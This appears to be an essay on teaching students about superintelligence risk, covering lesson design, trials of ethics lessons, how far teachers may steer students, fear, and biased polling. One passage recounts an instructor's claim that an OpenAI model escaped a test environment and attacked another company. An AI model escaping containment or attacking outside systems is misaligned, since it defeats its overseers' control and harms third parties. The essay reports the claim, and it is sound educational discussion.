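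- A: Every country agrees never to build superintelligence, and science continues at a human pace.
- B: Superintelligence exists, and elected governments decide what it may do.
- C: Superintelligence governs. People are healthy and rich but decide nothing important.
- D: People gradually stop having children. The last human dies peacefully in 2300, and AIs that can be happy carry on.
- E: The same as D, but the AIs feel nothing.

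Students then read a scenario in which a company could build a superintelligence within a year and expects it to cure most cancers. One team of inspectors puts the chance of losing control of it at 1 in 1,000, and another at 1 in 10. The government must decide whether to let the company go ahead. In pairs, students write questions that the scenario raises, and the class votes on which to discuss.

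In the second lesson, students debate in groups of four, with two arguing for letting the company go ahead and two arguing against. The first pair might say that people will die of cancer during any delay, or that a less careful company might get there first. The second pair might say that nobody could undo a loss of control, and that most of the people at risk have not agreed to it. The pairs then swap sides and make the opposite case as well as they can. Finally, they drop both sides and list the facts they would need in order to decide.

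In the third lesson, the class sits in a circle and discusses the question it chose. The teacher asks for reasons and counterexamples but does not give an opinion. Students then go to corners of the room labelled "allow", "allow with conditions", "forbid" and "not sure", explain their choice, and move if someone persuades them.

In the last lesson, students rank the outcomes again without looking at their first answers. They write down which argument changed their minds or, if none did, the best argument against their view. The rest of the lesson covers who makes decisions about AI and how people their age can influence those decisions, for example by replying to a government consultation.

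The five outcomes form ten pairs, so the teacher can count how many pairs each student reversed. A student who first ranked them A, B, C, D, E and then B, A, C, E, D reversed two of the ten. Class totals can hide such changes. If six students switched their first choice from A to B and six switched from B to A, the totals would be the same. The rankings of D and E also show whether students care if humanity's successors can feel anything, which the polls have not asked.

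The student questions and the circle in this sequence come from philosophy for children, a method that the American philosopher Matthew Lipman began developing around 1970. In a trial in 48 English primary schools with more than 3,000 pupils, those who had regular sessions made about two months' more progress in reading and mathematics than those who did not. A later trial in nearly 200 schools found no effect on reading. Neither trial tested whether pupils came to share their teachers' opinions.

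Having students swap sides comes from structured academic controversy, a method devised by the psychologists David and Roger Johnson. Their studies generally found that students learned more from it than from ordinary debate, but they were testing their own method. The corners come from an activity in the OECD / European Union framework, in which students decide which everyday tasks to give to AI and "switch corners if convinced". Students can see where their friends are standing, so their private rankings are better evidence of what they think than the corners they choose. Ranking before and after comes from deliberative polls. Nobody has tested all these steps together.

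### What trials have found

The best evidence that ethics lessons can change people's views comes from a trial about eating meat. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned 1,332 American university students to a class on either charitable giving or the ethics of eating meat. Each group read an article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. About 1,000 students answered, so the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about six points. Campus restaurant receipts showed that the share of the meat group's purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, while the charity group's stayed at 52%.

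A single class can therefore change both opinions and conduct. But the article on meat argued for vegetarianism, so the trial does not show what balanced teaching would do. The students could also act on the lesson by changing what they ate at lunch. The nearest comparison for extinction is Coleman and colleagues' 15-minute lesson in expected value, which barely changed adults' priorities.

Studies of AI lessons usually measure what students have learned. In 2022 Helen Zhang, Irene Lee and colleagues reported on a workshop for American middle-school students that combined technical lessons with ethics and careers. Afterwards most students could identify bias in AI systems, and nearly half described AI as more than a technical subject. The study had no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of this was due to the workshop.

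*The Influence of Prior Perception, Attitude, and Immediate Knowledge of AI* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger experiment on how teenagers react to bad news about AI. At a Chinese school, 836 students with an average age of 14 received questionnaires. Half, chosen at random, read estimates of how far AI could replace work in 19 industries. All the students then rated their willingness to work in each industry at about age 30, from 1 (very unwilling) to 4 (very willing).

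| Type of industry | Read about AI replacing jobs | Read nothing |
|---|---|---|
| More than half replaceable by AI | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Less replaceable | 2.41 | 2.48 |

After reading the estimates, students became slightly less willing to work in the riskier industries and even in the safer ones. The paper reports standardised effects of 0.60 and 0.52, which are far too large for such small differences. These figures may be the standard deviations, in which case the effects are about 0.2 and 0.1. Wang and colleagues suggest that the estimates made students feel insecure about work in general, but they did not measure insecurity or anxiety. The control group had nothing to read, which they acknowledge was a weakness, so the study cannot show whether any gloomy text about the economy would have had the same effect.

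No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether lessons change school students' views on superintelligence.

### Future engineers and university students

Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026), in *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, surveyed master's students in robotics and applied AI at Cranfield University in England, who may help to build advanced AI. Between 2023 and 2025, 98 students replied (61% of those invited). Of the respondents, 83% thought it important to reflect on the ethics of new technologies, but 41% had never taken an ethics course and only 34% had read a professional code of ethics. They learned about ethics mainly from the news and from talking to other students.

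About 40% of the students had a moral objection to some development in AI or robotics. When asked to explain, they mentioned autonomous weapons, surveillance and "AI girlfriends", and a few mentioned superintelligence. The students trusted themselves more than their profession. While 79% believed they would follow a professional code, only 48% thought engineers in general could realistically be expected to do so at all times.

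Oostveen and Eimontaite recommend teaching ethics early in an engineer's training. Their survey shows a lack of formal teaching, but it can't show that more would help, because they did not compare students before and after a course. Students over 25 were more likely to have read a code, but this doesn't show that teaching helps either, because many of them may have read it at work.

A few teachers have also given anecdotal accounts of presenting the arguments for existential risk. An instructor at an American public university, who writes online as dvd (2026), taught AI risk in courses on global politics and reported that most students thought AI could not go "rogue" because it has no desires and does nothing until prompted. Many suspected companies of talking about extinction to distract people from job losses and to avoid blame for defective products. The instructor told a summer class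 that an OpenAI model had escaped a test environment during a hacking exercise and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The students replied that OpenAI had told a model to hack and it had done so.

The students were not optimistic about AI, though. At least a plurality expected it to have taken the jobs they wanted by the time they graduated. They favoured pausing the use of AI, rather than research, so that people would have time to change their career plans. When told to assume that AI leaders sincerely feared extinction, they considered this good news because it might make the companies stop.

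A second instructor commented that some students had found the arguments for existential risk convincing, but many were sceptical. This instructor had assigned a scenario of rapid AI progress and an essay treating AI as a normal technology, and many students thought the scenario sounded like science fiction. Neither instructor ran a controlled study. dvd admits that students had probably picked up some of the course's ways of thinking. They accepted the distinction between narrow and general intelligence because "the guy who grades the exam says so".

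### How far a teacher may steer

Directive teaching aims to bring students to accept a particular view, while non-directive teaching aims only to help them examine it. Few people object when a teacher directively teaches that the Earth goes round the Sun, since the evidence settles the question. The philosopher Michael Hand argues that teachers should apply the same standard to moral questions, teaching a view as settled only if the evidence and arguments settle it and otherwise leaving the question open.

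Hand's criterion develops a proposal that Robert Dearden made in 1981. Dearden called a question controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable, regardless of how many people disagree. Hand has argued, for example, that schools should teach directively that homosexuality is not wrong, because the arguments against it fail, however many parents believe them. Presenting such a question as open, or an open question as settled, would mislead students about the strength of the arguments.

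Under Hand's criterion, whether teachers should present human extinction as bad depends on how it would happen. The case against killing everyone is as strong as any in ethics, so teachers can present it as settled. But Finneron-Burns and her critics offer serious arguments on both sides about whether a peaceful extinction, in which people stop having children, would be bad. Teachers should let students discuss that question without pushing them towards an answer.

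The evidence does not settle when superintelligence will arrive. Oostveen and Eimontaite wrote in February 2026 that it was "still far in the future", and by November many people in the industry thought it was imminent. A teacher can still be directive about the evidence behind a forecast of its arrival. When students said AI had hardly improved in recent years, dvd had them try GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to show them they were wrong. Hand's criterion supports correcting that mistake, but not telling students that superintelligence will arrive by a particular year.

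Whether to ban superintelligence depends on forecasts, on how much risk is acceptable to get cures, and on whether a ban would work. Reasonable people disagree about all three, so the question is open by Hand's criterion. A teacher could still teach as settled that nobody should build a machine they expect to kill everyone. Supporters and opponents of a ban can both accept that, because they disagree about whether superintelligence would be such a machine.

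Some philosophers and teachers prefer other criteria for deciding whether a question is open. Under the simplest, a question is open if many people disagree about it. Under another, teachers may treat a moral view as settled only if it follows from basic democratic values, such as equal rights. In *The Political Classroom* (2015), Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy discuss a third, under which a policy question is open if it is actively debated in public.

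| Criterion | Extinction would be bad | Superintelligence is near | It should be banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled if the reasons settle it (Hand) | Settled for killing, open for a peaceful end | Open | Open |
| Open if many people disagree | Open, since about a third of survey participants did not call extinction bad | Open | Open |
| Settled only if it follows from democratic values | Settled for killing, open for a peaceful end | Does not apply to forecasts | Open |
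| Open if it is a live public issue | Settled, since no party campaigns for extinction | Open | Open |

All four criteria leave the question of a ban open, so teachers can teach it without choosing between them. But new evidence could make the criteria give different answers. If researchers proved that nobody could control a superintelligence, for example, Hand's criterion might allow teachers to argue for a ban while politicians were still debating it. A teacher in England who did so could break the law, because the Education Act 1996 forbids schools to promote partisan political views.

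Hand's criterion also requires someone to judge whether the reasons settle a question, and people with strong opinions tend to think they do. A teacher who fears superintelligence might sincerely regard the case for a ban as proven, while another who works with an AI company might regard it as refuted. The criterion based on public debate is harder to abuse because anyone can check what politicians are arguing about, but politicians can keep a question open by ignoring the evidence. Because experts disagree about superintelligence, teachers have good reason to treat a question about it as open when they are in doubt.

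### Jonas on fear

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people should pay more attention to bad prognoses than to good ones. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, first published in German in 1979, he argued that modern technology can do damage too large and lasting to correct, so we have a duty to imagine its distant effects and let ourselves fear them. He thought fear helps us understand what we value, because we often notice how much something matters only when we might lose it.

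Jonas also held that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, however large the possible benefit, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. Under expected value theory, by contrast, a large enough benefit can justify a small chance of extinction. On Jonas's view, curing cancer could not justify even the 1 in 1,000 chance in the lesson scenario.

But Jonas allows great risks to be taken to prevent a greater evil, and advocates of superintelligence can appeal to this exception. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of dying out this century from pandemics and war, and a superintelligence would halve that chance but add a 0.1% risk of its own, for a total of about 0.6%. Someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should then build it, but should refuse if its own risk were 10%. Both sides can offer a bad prognosis, so students still have to ask which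 prognosis is more likely.

Fear can also harm students without helping them decide anything. The teacher in Melbourne told Selwyn and colleagues that some topics were not "palatable" for 13- and 14-year-olds and that she worried about "freaking out" students. One girl remembered a class watching an old David Attenborough programme about climate change. It seemed to predict humanity would begin to decline by 2035, and "everybody started freaking out and screaming".

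Most of the evidence on anxiety about the future concerns climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. Of these, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 56% agreed that humanity is doomed. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives. Those who thought their government was responding badly tended to be more distressed. The survey did not separate the effects of lessons from those of news, friends or the weather.

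Experiments suggest that frightening messages can change people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples in 2015 and found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do. Many were about health risks that people can reduce, for example by stopping smoking or getting vaccinated. Students have no such remedy for superintelligence, so a lesson that only frightened them might leave them feeling helpless.

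The American students' fears were mostly about money. Many raised their hands to agree with "I believe I will personally starve to death" because of AI, even though they dismissed the danger of rogue AI. If they are typical, avoiding the subject of extinction would not protect students from dread about AI. But schoolchildren generally have to attend their lessons, unlike the university students who chose to take these courses.

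Jonas wrote about the duties of people who can decide what to build, so his argument is weaker as a reason to frighten children. Teachers can follow him by having students consider the worst outcomes, without trying to make them afraid. Philosophers dispute his rule about bad prognoses, so by Hand's criterion students should examine it as one view among others. Teachers can also save the subject for older students, avoid graphic descriptions of extinction, and leave time to discuss what people are doing about the risk. These precautions are sensible, but nobody has tested whether they reduce anxiety about superintelligence.

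### Using taught views as evidence

If schools teach students that superintelligence is dangerous and a later poll shows that students fear it, the poll is little evidence of whether the fear is justified, because it may only measure the effect of the lessons. If a government wrote those lessons and then cited the poll to support its policy, it would in effect be citing views it had taught.

Teaching makes students' answers less independent, even when teachers don't intend to steer them. Suppose a pollster surveys 1,000 students in 40 classes of 25, and answers within each class have a correlation of 0.2 because the students share a teacher. By the formula for correlated answers, the survey carries as much information as about 172 independent answers (1,000/(1 + 24 × 0.2)). If all 40 teachers use the same lesson pack, answers will also be correlated between classes, and adding more classes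 will not solve the problem.

Teaching students about a subject does not always make their judgements worse as evidence. Students who have learned arithmetic agree about sums because they can work them out. Rawls wanted people to know the facts before making moral judgements, and a student who has never heard of superintelligence cannot have a considered view of it. Students who have not been taught about it may still get their opinions from films or companies' advertising. Students' judgements are better evidence if lessons helped them to assess the arguments than if lessons merely gave them a conclusion.

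One way to address the circularity is to use balanced materials that both supporters and opponents of superintelligence accept as fair, as in a well-run citizens' assembly. These materials would still have some influence, because somebody has to choose which positions to include. A teaching pack that gave equal space to building superintelligence soon and building it later would look balanced but leave out the option of never building it.

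Researchers can also measure views before and after the lessons, as in the two rankings, and report both sets of answers. A control group without the lessons would show how much views changed for other reasons. But researchers could not tell from a change in views whether students had learned something or adopted their teacher's views.

Researchers could test whether lessons on superintelligence push students toward the writers' views by randomly giving classes a lesson pack written by either supporters or opponents of superintelligence. Suppose 60% of students in both groups wanted a ban at first, and afterwards 75% did in the classes with the opponents' pack and 55% in the classes with the supporters' pack. The 20-point gap would be due to who wrote the lessons. If both groups ended at about 70%, it would be more plausible that the students were responding to something the packs had in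 common, which could be basic facts about AI or a shared mistake.

The remaining reply is to disclose who wrote and paid for the lessons. The European framework had support from CodeAI, formerly Code.org, an American non-profit whose donors have included Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A reader who knows this might look more carefully at the framework's claim that AI is only a tool, though the connection doesn't make the framework wrong. Disclosure helps researchers more than students, who may see a sponsor's name and still accept whatever will be on the exam. Pollsters could use it by asking young people whether they have had lessons on superintelligence and whose materials those lessons used.
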